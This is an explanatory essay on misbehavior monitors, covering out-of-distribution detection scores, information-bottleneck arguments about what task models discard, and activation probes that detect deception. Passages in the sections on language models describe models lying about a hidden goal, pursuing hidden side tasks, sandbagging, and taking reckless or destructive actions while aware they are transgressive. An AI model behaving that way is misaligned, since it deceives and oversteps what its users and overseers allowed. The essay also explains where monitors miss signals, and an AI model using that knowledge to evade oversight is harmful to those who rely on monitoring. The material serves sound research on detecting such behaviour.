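# Misbehavior monitors and the features a task model ignores

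## What a monitor reads and what a task model can ignore

A misbehavior monitor is a rule or model that scores an AI system for signs of trouble. The monitored system, called the task model, might be an image classifier or a language model that writes code. Trouble here means either an input unlike anything in the training data or an answer meant to deceive. Many monitors use the task model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Activations are easy to collect because the network already computes them, and they can contain signs of trouble that don't appear in the output. But training shaped them for the task model's job, which usually didn't include detecting trouble.

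A classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs may well label a photograph of an airplane "dog" with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that such a classifier is the wrong tool for detecting airplanes. The airplane can get that label without looking like a dog, as long as it shares the features the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats.

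### From photograph to answer

The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixel values. The encoder (here, every layer except the last) turns the grid into features, say a list of 512 numbers. For each class, the last layer computes a logit, a raw score that is a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

Suppose the airplane gets a logit of 5 for dog and 1 for cat. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probability of dog is 148.4 / (148.4 + 2.7), or 98%, and the probability of cat is 2%. The two probabilities add up to 100% for any photograph, so there is never any left for "neither".

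Logits of −5 and −9 would also give 98%, because softmax depends only on the gap between them. So a monitor needs the logits, not just the probabilities, to distinguish a photograph that scores high for dog from one that scores low for both animals but lower for cat. A monitor can also use an earlier stage and compare the airplane's features with those of the training photographs, or it can bypass the task model and run its own encoder on the pixels. Each stage is a function of the stage before it, so information that the task model's encoder drops can't be recovered from the features, logits or probabilities.

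*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as any trusted system that flags specific behaviors in another, usually more powerful, model. It compares black-box and white-box monitors. Black-box monitors read the text that goes into and comes out of a language model. White-box monitors read the model's activations, which it produces at every layer for every piece of text. They often use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict a label such as honest or deceptive.

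### Unfamiliar inputs

The airplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A new photograph of a dog, from the same source as the training photographs, is in-distribution. Researchers usually divide OOD inputs into those with semantic shift, where the classes are new, and those with covariate shift, where the classes are the same but their appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle, a category it has no label for, and covariate shift with a system deployed at night.

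*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given an image does not. Under semantic shift, the training and test labels do not overlap. The paper also notes that the distinction can be ambiguous. If the training classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the network may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", so a cat could be either a new class or an odd-looking example of an old one.

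*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, holds that an ideal system should handle covariate shift and flag only semantic shift. That seems right for a dog photographed in fog, if the classifier still identifies it correctly. It is less obviously right for the system at night, whose accuracy may have dropped without anyone noticing. Judging a monitor's score requires deciding which changes count as problems.

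### Scoring the monitor

The most common summary of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad case above a random normal one. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect performance is 1. For example, if a monitor gives three pet photographs (the normal cases) suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two airplane photographs (the bad cases) scores of 0.4 and 0.9, the airplane scores higher in five of the six airplane–pet pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

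AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who deploys a monitor has to pick one. At a threshold of 0.5, this monitor catches one of the two airplanes and flags one of the three pets, so its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases it flags, is 33%.

OOD papers often report FPR@95 instead. With 100 pets and 100 airplanes, the threshold is set so that 95 of the pets pass as normal. If 30 airplanes also pass, FPR@95 is 30%. Lower is better. This threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so FPR@95 measures the miss rate.

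The name is confusing, and the confusion causes real misreadings. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and in OOD papers "positive" usually means normal, a convention that Yang and colleagues state outright. A false positive is then an airplane that slipped through. Papers on deception probes usually do the reverse. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, treat an agent's steps as positive from the point where it starts on a hidden side task, so their false positives are innocent steps that the monitor flagged. "3% FPR" in a probe paper is a false-alarm rate, while "3% FPR@95" in an OOD paper means that 3% of the bad inputs got past. (AUROC survives the change of convention. Reverse both the labels and the scores, and every pairwise comparison comes out as before.)

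A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still be weak. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by language model agents that use software tools, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of the agent runs that contain falsification when its threshold is set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it is set to flag 1%. An operator with 10,000 neutral turns a day who cut false alarms from 200 to 100 would therefore lose two thirds of the catches. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would tolerate, while the catch rate at these strict thresholds depends on the few neutral turns that look most suspicious to the probe.

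### Three ways to ignore something

Saying that the cat–dog classifier "ignores" what makes an airplane an airplane could mean three things: the information is absent from its features, the information is there but the prediction doesn't depend on it, or a monitor has the information but gives it too little weight. These problems need different repairs, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

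Li and colleagues give a clear example in which information seems to be missing from a model's features. They trained a small image network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A standard detector that measures distance from the training features got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A better detector might have found a difference, so this result doesn't prove that the information is missing. A stronger test is to train a classifier on labeled features of both kinds and see whether it can separate them. Li and colleagues ran this test on larger networks with a linear classifier, and some of the overlap remained.

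Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Domain Feature Collapse*. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help with diagnosis, but a monitor would need that fact to reject a picture of a handwritten digit. They prove that training discards such facts under idealized compression. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove a corresponding result for networks that learn without labels. When the information is missing, a monitor needs another encoder whose training made that information useful.

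The classifier can ignore information that its features contain. The probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between two weighted sums of the features. That difference is also a weighted sum, so it depends on a single direction in the 512-dimensional feature space. Shifting the features along any of the 511 directions perpendicular to it doesn't change the output probabilities. The features could clearly encode the airplane's wings in those directions, and the classifier would still output "dog" with 98% probability.

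*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) makes a similar split in ordinary image classifiers. It separates the features into a component along the weights of the predicted class and a residual perpendicular to it. With many classes the split is less clean than in the cat–dog case, because part of the residual still affects the other classes' logits. Within each class, the residuals of in-distribution images tend to point the same way, and those of OOD images mostly don't. When the information a monitor needs is in the features but the task model ignores it, the monitor can read that part of the features and doesn't need a second encoder.

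Underweighted information is a flaw in the monitor, which reads the revealing feature but gives it too little weight. For example, a monitor might take 100 independent features, measure how many standard deviations each one lies from its average, and add up the squares. A normal photograph would score about 100, give or take 14. A photograph of an airplane that is ordinary on 99 features and four standard deviations off on the last would score about 115, which is not unusual, even though the last feature alone would have been enough to detect it.

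Something similar happens with deception probes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on a language model's activations while it played deceptive and honest roles. When they tested the probe on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it got an AUROC of 0.606. They then trained a second probe on sandbagging examples, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations varied most. This probe got 0.869 on held-out sandbagging examples. So the activations carried the signal, but the role-play probe weighted them poorly for detecting sandbagging. A better weighting is hard to find without labeled examples of the misbehavior the probe is meant to detect.

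The same information can be both unread and underweighted, because "unread" describes the task model and "underweighted" describes the monitor. The airplane's wings might have no effect on the classifier's output and also get too little weight in the monitor's sum. The repairs can't replace each other. If a monitor has bad weights, adding a second encoder gives it more features to weight badly.

### What counts as the task for a language model

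A language model's task can't be stated as briefly as a cat–dog classifier's. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes this order. A user gives the model a specific job, such as fixing a bug, only after this training.

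A model trained to predict text benefits from features for nearly everything people write about. To continue a novel in which a suspect lies to a detective, it helps to keep track of what happened, what the suspect claims and what the detective believes. Fixing the bug may need none of this, but the model already has these features when it receives the bug report. So while the classifier may have no feature for wings, a large language model very likely has features that bear on honesty, and the worry is less that information is absent than that it is unread or underweighted.

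*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for this breadth. The researchers looked for directions in activation space that separate deceptive arguments from honest ones, projecting out each direction they found and searching again. They counted 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion, but their probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion. The breadth seems to come with scale, so someone building a monitor for a small model can't assume it.

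*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that does this has to compute something about the deception, such as which facts would expose it, even if its assigned task doesn't require any such computation. A monitor might find those computations in the model's activations.

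Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a case where a monitor cannot detect a lie from the text. Two language models, which researchers had trained for the purpose, both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one is telling the truth. Although the transcripts have identical structure once the models' written reasoning is removed, a probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Two separately trained models could differ internally for reasons other than lying. But the probe was trained on a broad collection of other falsehoods, mostly statements that contradict something earlier in a conversation, so it is less likely to have picked up a quirk of this pair. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analyses of its internals indicate it is aware, while acting,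 that the actions are transgressive.

Even if a model has to compute something to misbehave, it may have no single feature that is active whenever it does. Smith and colleagues first describe the easy case, where a feature is active whenever the model deceives, either because it helps cause the deception or as a side product (a feature for true versus false statements would do). They then describe cases where no such feature need exist. A model that its developers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may do so by reflex, without computing what Alice will believe. A giant lookup table could output lies with no internal pattern at all. More realistically, a chess program may often play discovered attacks without having any feature for them, because its search finds each one separately. Smith and colleagues don't think that exact mechanism is very plausible for language models,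 but they argue that a regularity in behavior doesn't guarantee a common internal cause. A monitor needs that common cause if it has to work on new lies.

### The case for reading more, and the case against

The thesis at issue is that a monitor should read more than the task model needs for its job, because the signs of trouble often lie in features the task model can ignore. The main opposing view starts from the observation that most of those features are also irrelevant to trouble. Lighting, camera, phrasing and length are nuisance features, which vary between inputs without bearing on the property the monitor is meant to detect. Including them makes the monitor's score noisier, as in the sum over 100 features above, and the monitor may learn to raise the alarm when the camera changes.

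Li and colleagues restricted a distance-based detector to the principal components most useful for spotting a particular set of OOD images, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the OOD images to choose the components, and the components that suited one set made the detector worse on others. A defender of the thesis can argue that the signal was in the features all along, while a defender of the rival can answer that nobody would have found it without being told what to look for. Much of the disagreement is about whether one can tell the useful extra features from the nuisance ones in advance.

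## How training for a task discards information

No scoring rule can recover information that the encoder dropped, so anyone building a monitor would like to know in advance what an encoder is likely to drop. The usual argument comes from information theory. It assumes that training pushes a network toward features that hold only what the task needs, and then proves that such features are useless for detecting certain inputs. Most of the disagreement is about whether trained networks resemble the ones in the proofs.

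### Counting the bits

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among ten equally likely classes has about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10). The mutual information I(x;y) is the average number of bits by which learning x reduces the uncertainty about y, and it is zero exactly when x and y are independent. From here on, x is the input, z is the list of features the encoder computes from x, and y is the label.

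Features are sufficient for a label if they predict it as well as the whole input would, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). A complete copy of the input is always sufficient. Sufficient features are minimal if they hold as little information about the input as sufficiency allows. For sufficient features, as for any others, the total splits into two parts:

I(x;z) = I(z;y) + I(x;z|y)

Here I(z;y) is the information in the features that helps predict the label. The rest, I(x;z|y), is superfluous. It is what the features reveal about the input beyond the label, such as the color of the dog's collar.

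Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to trade these off. In the form used here, its loss is

L = I(x;z) − βI(z;y)

Each bit the features hold about the input adds 1 to the loss, and each bit they hold about the label subtracts β. Developers normally train classifiers to make fewer prediction errors, not to minimize this loss, and the theorems below assume that the effect is much the same.

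Suppose each input is a drawing of a circle or a square, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally common, and the task is to name the shape. Shape is then the class and color is the domain, the kind of image it is. They are independent and have one bit each. With β = 2, the options are:

| What the features keep | I(x;z) | I(z;y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
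| Color | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape and color | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping only the shape gives the lowest loss, because color costs a bit and predicts nothing.

The general proof works the same way. Features that only record the label are sufficient and contain no superfluous information. Minimal features can't contain more superfluous information than these do, so they contain none either. Someone who knows the label therefore learns nothing more about the drawing from the features. Since the label contains no information about the color, the features don't either.

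*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) proves more broadly that sufficient features are as insensitive as possible to nuisances if and only if they are minimal. The paper defines a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label. What counts as a nuisance therefore depends on the task, so color is a nuisance for naming shapes even when a monitor's only job is to flag blue drawings.

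A monitor that reads the shape-only features can only give one score to circles and another to squares. A random blue drawing and a random red one have the same shape, and therefore the same score, half the time. Each has the higher-scoring shape a quarter of the time. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5, whatever the two scores are.

### Label blindness and domain feature collapse

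In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang and colleagues apply this argument to networks that learn without labels. Such a network still trains on an objective, called a surrogate task, such as recognizing that two altered images came from the same photograph or working out how far an image was rotated. Their label blindness theorem assumes that the input has two independent parts and that the surrogate task depends on only one. If the features are sufficient for the surrogate task and minimize the bottleneck loss, they contain no information about the other part, so a monitor of those features can't detect a new label that depends on that part.

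Careful selection of the training data doesn't help. Suppose the surrogate task depends only on whose face is in the picture, and a developer trains on happy and neutral faces in the hope of detecting angry ones. If expression is independent of identity, this selection leaves the mix of identities as it was, and the network learns the same features it would have learned anyway. (With real photographs of faces, the detectors they built on unlabeled training scored close to chance.)

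Training without labels is not a general cure for the cat–dog classifier's trouble with airplanes. The theorem implies that any objective that compresses the input ignores some of the information in it. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier result, the No Free Generalization theorem. If one representation holds less information about the input than another, there is always some label that only the fuller one helps predict.

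However, this label might be a contrived combination of pixels that nobody cares about. Training on an objective that requires many different features might discard only information that no monitor needs, and Yang and colleagues expect unlabeled methods to work when the surrogate task is closely related to the labels. Predicting text requires many different features, since most facts about a passage help predict some part of it.

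*Domain Feature Collapse* applies the argument to ordinary supervised training on a single domain, such as X-rays. Yang and colleagues define domain features as the smallest part of the input that determines its domain, and require it to be independent of the features that determine the class. They prove that if every training image comes from the same domain, sufficient features that minimize the bottleneck loss contain no information about the domain features. For example, a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the purple. The theorem mainly concerns narrow tasks. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, covers so many domains that its images have almost no domain features in this sense.

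Both theorems assume that the encoder is deterministic, that the input splits cleanly into independent parts and that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Real images don't split so cleanly. For example, a feature that measures how cloudy a lung looks might take an unusual value on a handwritten digit, and a monitor could detect that even if the network has no feature for "this is an X-ray".

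### What a tenth of a bit is worth

Real training may also stop short of the minimum and leave some domain information behind. Both papers use Fano's inequality to argue that a small remainder doesn't help much. Let d be the domain a monitor has to guess, k the number of possible domains and e the probability that the guess is wrong. Then

H_b(e) + e log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(d) − I(z;d)

where H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If there are two domains, normal and foreign, log₂(k − 1) is zero. If they are equally common, H(d) is 1. Features that retain 0.1 bit about the domain therefore give H_b(e) ≥ 0.9, which requires e to be at least 0.316. Any monitor that reads only these features will be wrong at least 32% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With 0.01 bit the minimum error is 44%, and with half a bit it is 11%.

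These figures are for a balanced test set. If only 1% of inputs are foreign, the total uncertainty about the domain is 0.08 bits, and a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong 1% of the time.

The inequality also supports inferences in only one direction. If a monitor makes few errors, the features must contain the information, but a monitor that makes many errors may just be using the features badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on domain feature collapse don't measure the mutual information directly.

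The exclusive-or (XOR) function is an extreme case. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses it to illustrate information that only a combination of variables carries. Suppose a network has two on–off features, each on half the time, and an input is foreign exactly when the two differ. Together the features identify every foreign input, but each alone is uninformative, and every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

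### Whether real networks compress

The theorems would be alarming if networks routinely kept only the minimum information their task requires. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed a theory close to this, which *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) summarizes in two phases. A network first fits the labels, gaining information about them, and then compresses, discarding irrelevant information about the input. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported seeing both phases in small networks and credited the compression with helping networks generalize to new data.

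Westphal and colleagues recount two objections that followed. Saxe and colleagues found that compression depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with tanh, which levels off at both ends, compressed, but networks with the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, generalized well without compressing.

Goldfeld and colleagues objected that in a network without randomness, I(x;z) is either infinite or constant, so training can't reduce it. Roughly, two slightly different photographs produce slightly different features, and with unlimited precision the features would identify the photograph. Many earlier studies had sorted activations into bins before counting bits, so they measured how tightly the activations cluster.

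In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 small networks whose units output only 0 or 1. They found that with 10,000 test images, the usual method of estimating information is reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. In much wider layers, nearly every image produces its own pattern of outputs, and the estimate comes out near 13.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000) whatever the network has learned. This undermines many earlier results, including some on binary networks.

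Within the reliable range, compression occurred to some degree on all four datasets. In a large majority of experiments, the information at the end of training was at least 25% below its peak. One network that classified handwritten digits ended only slightly above 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits, which means that its last hidden layer had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one per digit. But compression didn't reliably go with accuracy. The rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 depending on the architecture and dataset, partly because a layer can also compress by losing information the task needs.

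So compression does happen, at least in layers this small, though it isn't the general explanation of good performance that its proponents hoped for. (Westphal and colleagues propose a different measure, under which networks with all five activation functions they tried show compression. This doesn't rescue the blindness theorems, which use the original one.)

For ordinary networks, Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, link the loss of superfluous information to neural collapse, the tendency of features of images in the same class to contract toward a single point late in training. They rescale the features so that the longest has length 1, and add a little random noise with standard deviation σ so that the information is finite. The superfluous information is then at most V/(2σ²) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits),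 where V is the average squared distance of the features from their class average.

If σ and V are both 0.01, the limit is 50 nats, or 72 bits, which rules out very little. If V shrinks to 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.7 bits. This kind of contraction weakens superfluous information before removing it, and how much a monitor can still read depends on how precisely it can measure the features.

Achille and Soatto prove a bound that still applies when compression is incomplete. The features' information about any nuisance is at most I(x;z) − I(x;y). If the features hold 10 bits about the image and the label accounts for 3.3 of them, up to 6.7 bits could be about nuisances such as the domain or the lighting, and the bound doesn't determine which.

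Training isn't the only cause of information loss. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine ImageNet classifiers. Excluding layers that process one position at a time, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer, but only 10% to 40% at the last layer in seven of the networks. The best predictor of how much it recovered was how far the layer reduced the number of values in its input.

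Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones had different effects in different architectures, so the losses can't all be due to the labels. These figures are also lower limits on the information a layer holds, since larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck. A monitor can avoid some of this loss by reading an earlier layer, which holds at least as much information about the input as the layers computed from it.

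### Domains that training never included

The argument about domains has a more basic problem, which is that the bottleneck loss depends only on what the encoder does with training inputs. Suppose every training drawing is red. One encoder could output the shape and ignore color. Another could output the shape for red drawings and a third value for anything blue. The two encoders are identical on the training data, so they have the same loss. On blue drawings, a monitor of the first encoder has an AUROC of 0.5, while a monitor of the second can have an AUROC of 1.

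The loss alone can't make an encoder insensitive to a domain that training left out. A domain label that never varies has zero entropy, so every encoder's output has zero mutual information with it on the training data, even if the encoder copies the whole image. The proofs in *Domain Feature Collapse* set aside variables with zero entropy, which is awkward because the domain is constant in training. The theorem is more relevant to domain features that vary within the training images, such as the graininess of X-rays. Outside the range that training covered, the encoder's behavior depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the kinds of solution that the training algorithm tends to find.

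For example, the last hidden layer of Nothnagel and Geiger's digit classifier has ten on–off units and so 1,024 possible patterns, but digits mostly produce only ten of them. A photograph of a shoe might produce one of those ten, or it might produce one of the other 1,014, which would make it easy to flag. The 3.3 bits measured on digits are compatible with either outcome.

In *Semantic or Covariate?*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a case where training does make a classifier insensitive to new values. They trained a linear classifier on inputs of four numbers. The averages of the four classes differed only in the first two numbers, and all four numbers included random noise. During training, the weights on the last two numbers shrank almost to zero. When test inputs had unusual values in those two numbers, detectors that used the classifier's output had an AUROC of about 0.51,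 compared with 0.73 to 0.80 when the change was in one of the first two.

The last two numbers varied randomly during training without affecting the label, so any weight on them caused errors, and training removed it. If those numbers had been zero in every training input, their weights would not have affected the loss and would have stayed at their random starting values unless a separate penalty on large weights shrank them.

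As a rough rule, a network probably learns to ignore a property that varied in training but didn't matter, such as the background behind the cats and dogs. Its response to a property that never varied is more a matter of chance. That response is often poor, and the single-domain classifiers in *Domain Feature Collapse* let through many foreign images that a more broadly trained encoder caught. But the bottleneck loss doesn't make such failures inevitable.

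### Coarse labels

Long and colleagues also tested real images in which the irrelevant property did vary. ImageNet has 126 classes of dog. They trained one network to tell 100 of these breeds apart. They trained another with the same 100 breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested how well ten standard detectors could separate the remaining 26 breeds from the 100 used in training.

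The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 with the network that had learned the breeds, and from 0.48 to 0.52 with the network that had learned only "dog". The paper tracks one detector during the second network's training, and its AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout. The second network was still useful for detecting new kinds of non-dog objects, which the same detectors found with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.82.

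Training a classifier to label all breeds "dog" does not reward it for encoding the features that distinguish a beagle from other breeds. The dogs in its training data varied a lot by breed, but the correct label never depended on breed. If the classifier is later shown a beagle, its first, "dog" is still the correct label. The monitor fails only if it was meant to detect new breeds.

Long and colleagues explain the result with a theorem showing that if two groups of inputs differ only in directions along which the class averages are the same, the classifier's output can't distinguish them. The proof assumes a linear classifier and classes that follow bell curves of the same width, and it applies only to the output. In the example with four numbers, the information was still there, and a monitor that read the numbers directly could have detected the change. For the dogs, the evidence suggests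 that the information was lost, because the score of a detector that measures distances between features also fell from 0.74 to 0.50. However, a detector trained on labeled examples of the new breeds might still have found a difference.

Merging classes doesn't always erase the distinction between them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. After a network learned the five labels perfectly, its features formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. An algorithm given only the number of groups per cluster could separate them, and a linear classifier trained on the resulting groups identified the ten original classes in new images with over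 93% accuracy.

By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 2.7 bits of information, but five equally common labels supply only 2.3. The network therefore kept at least 0.4 of the one bit that merging removed, while a minimal representation would have kept none of it. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data, but it appeared in only two of the three network families tested.

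These results are more consistent than they first seem. When the same researchers used natural groupings from CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes, the network confused bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but it still distinguished buses and trains from bicycles. A network probably needs different features to recognize airplanes and dogs because they have so little in common, and traces of those features survive even when both get the same label. Dog breeds are similar enough that the network can use one set of features to recognize them all.

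Training is therefore most likely to discard the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar input from the familiar inputs it most resembles. A developer who expects to need that information can preserve it by training on finer labels than the task requires, as the network that learned 100 breeds shows. This requires data that someone has already labeled in that much detail.

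## What novelty scores built on a classifier's features measure

In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) noted with surprise that scores computed from a classifier's outputs work fairly well for detecting new kinds of object. Dietterich had argued that they shouldn't, because a classifier that discarded everything its labels don't require would be a poor detector. The standard scores need only the trained classifier and its ordinary training data, not examples of out-of-distribution inputs. They differ in which of the network's numbers they use and how they weight them, so they miss different inputs.

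### Scores from the logits

The last layer computes the logit for class k from the list of features z:

ℓ_k = w_k · z + b_k

Here w_k holds one weight per feature for that class, and b_k is a constant. The simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, is the probability of the predicted class:

max_k exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_i exp(ℓ_i)

A monitor flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is low. This score measures how clearly one class beats the others, on the assumption that one of them is right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it but warned that the probability is misleading on its own. Networks also give high probabilities to wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs, so the score works only because normal inputs tend to get even higher ones.

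The maximum logit, max_k ℓ_k, leaves out the softmax step, so it measures the strength of the evidence for the best-matching class without comparing it with the evidence for other classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many similar dog breeds, so softmax can split the probability for a normal photograph of a dog among several of them. The maximum softmax probability is then low, even though the logits for those breeds are all high. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit for large problems because the number of classes doesn't affect it.

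Energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a score, adds up the evidence for all the classes:

E = −log Σ_i exp(ℓ_i)

Normal inputs should have low energy, so the number to compare with the other scores is −E. It is never below the maximum logit, and it exceeds it by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes). The cat–dog classifier might produce these scores:

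| Photograph | Logits (dog, cat) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a dog | 10, 2 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10.0 |
| Pet that could be either | 9, 9 | 50% | 9 | 9.7 |
| Airplane | 5, 1 | 98% | 5 | 5.0 |

By maximum softmax probability, the ambiguous pet is the most suspicious of the three. By the other two scores, it's the airplane.

The three scores are linked by an identity:

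log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − negative energy

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for normal inputs, so subtracting them cancels much of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a normal image and a photograph of a house number maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the threshold.

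Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training distribution. The classifier's loss doesn't guarantee this, since adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 without changing the loss. The loss depends only on the gaps between logits, and their overall level is a by-product of how the network produces those gaps. A separate explanation is needed for why that level would indicate how probable an input is.

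Li and colleagues object to all the logit scores, arguing that uncertainty about which label applies is different from uncertainty about whether any label does. They tested whether the scores could separate photographs of new classes from ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had accepted several labels, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores can also make the opposite mistake and rate novel images as familiar. On photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, they did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 was over 60%.

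Their example from language is less convincing. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another let through 95% of sentence pairs written about image captions, which its training data didn't include. But the model's labels still apply to those pairs, so this is a covariate shift, and a monitor arguably should let them through if the model handles them correctly.

### Scores from distances between features

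A monitor can also ignore the logits and compare an input's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), starts with the average features μ_c of each class c. The next ingredient is a covariance matrix S, which records how features vary and vary together around their class averages, pooled over all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, rescaled by that variation:

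D² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The effect of S⁻¹ is easier to see along the principal components of the variation within classes. If y_i is the input's distance from the class average along component i, and λ_i is the usual variance along it, then

D² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

A departure of 5 along a component with a standard deviation of 10 adds 0.25 to the score. A departure of only 0.5 along a component with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25. The score therefore measures how unusual the features are for the nearest class, and it can be very sensitive to directions that hardly vary in training, whether or not the classifier uses them. (The original method also alters the input slightly before scoring it, and combines the scores from several layers.)

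The formula treats every class as a bell-shaped cloud of points with the same shape and orientation. The nearest-neighbor score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption. It divides each list of features by its length, u = z / ‖z‖, and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training image:

score = ‖u − u_(k)‖

A large distance means that fewer than k training images have a similar mix of features. Measuring the distance to, for example, the 50th closest image instead of the closest keeps one odd training image from making a foreign input look normal. Dividing the feature vector by its length discards the overall strength of the features, which the maximum logit depends on.

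### The familiarity hypothesis

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that better classifiers tend to be better at detecting new classes, though one might expect the opposite if training discards whatever the labels don't need. On small benchmarks, a network's accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. After longer training and other standard improvements to the classifier, the plain maximum logit performed about as well as the best specialized method. The correlation is weaker across networks of very different designs. For a varied set of networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones, but within a single family of networks both were at least 0.99. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), which compares many pretrained networks,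 reports that even large advantages in accuracy, often over 10 points, don't necessarily bring better detection.

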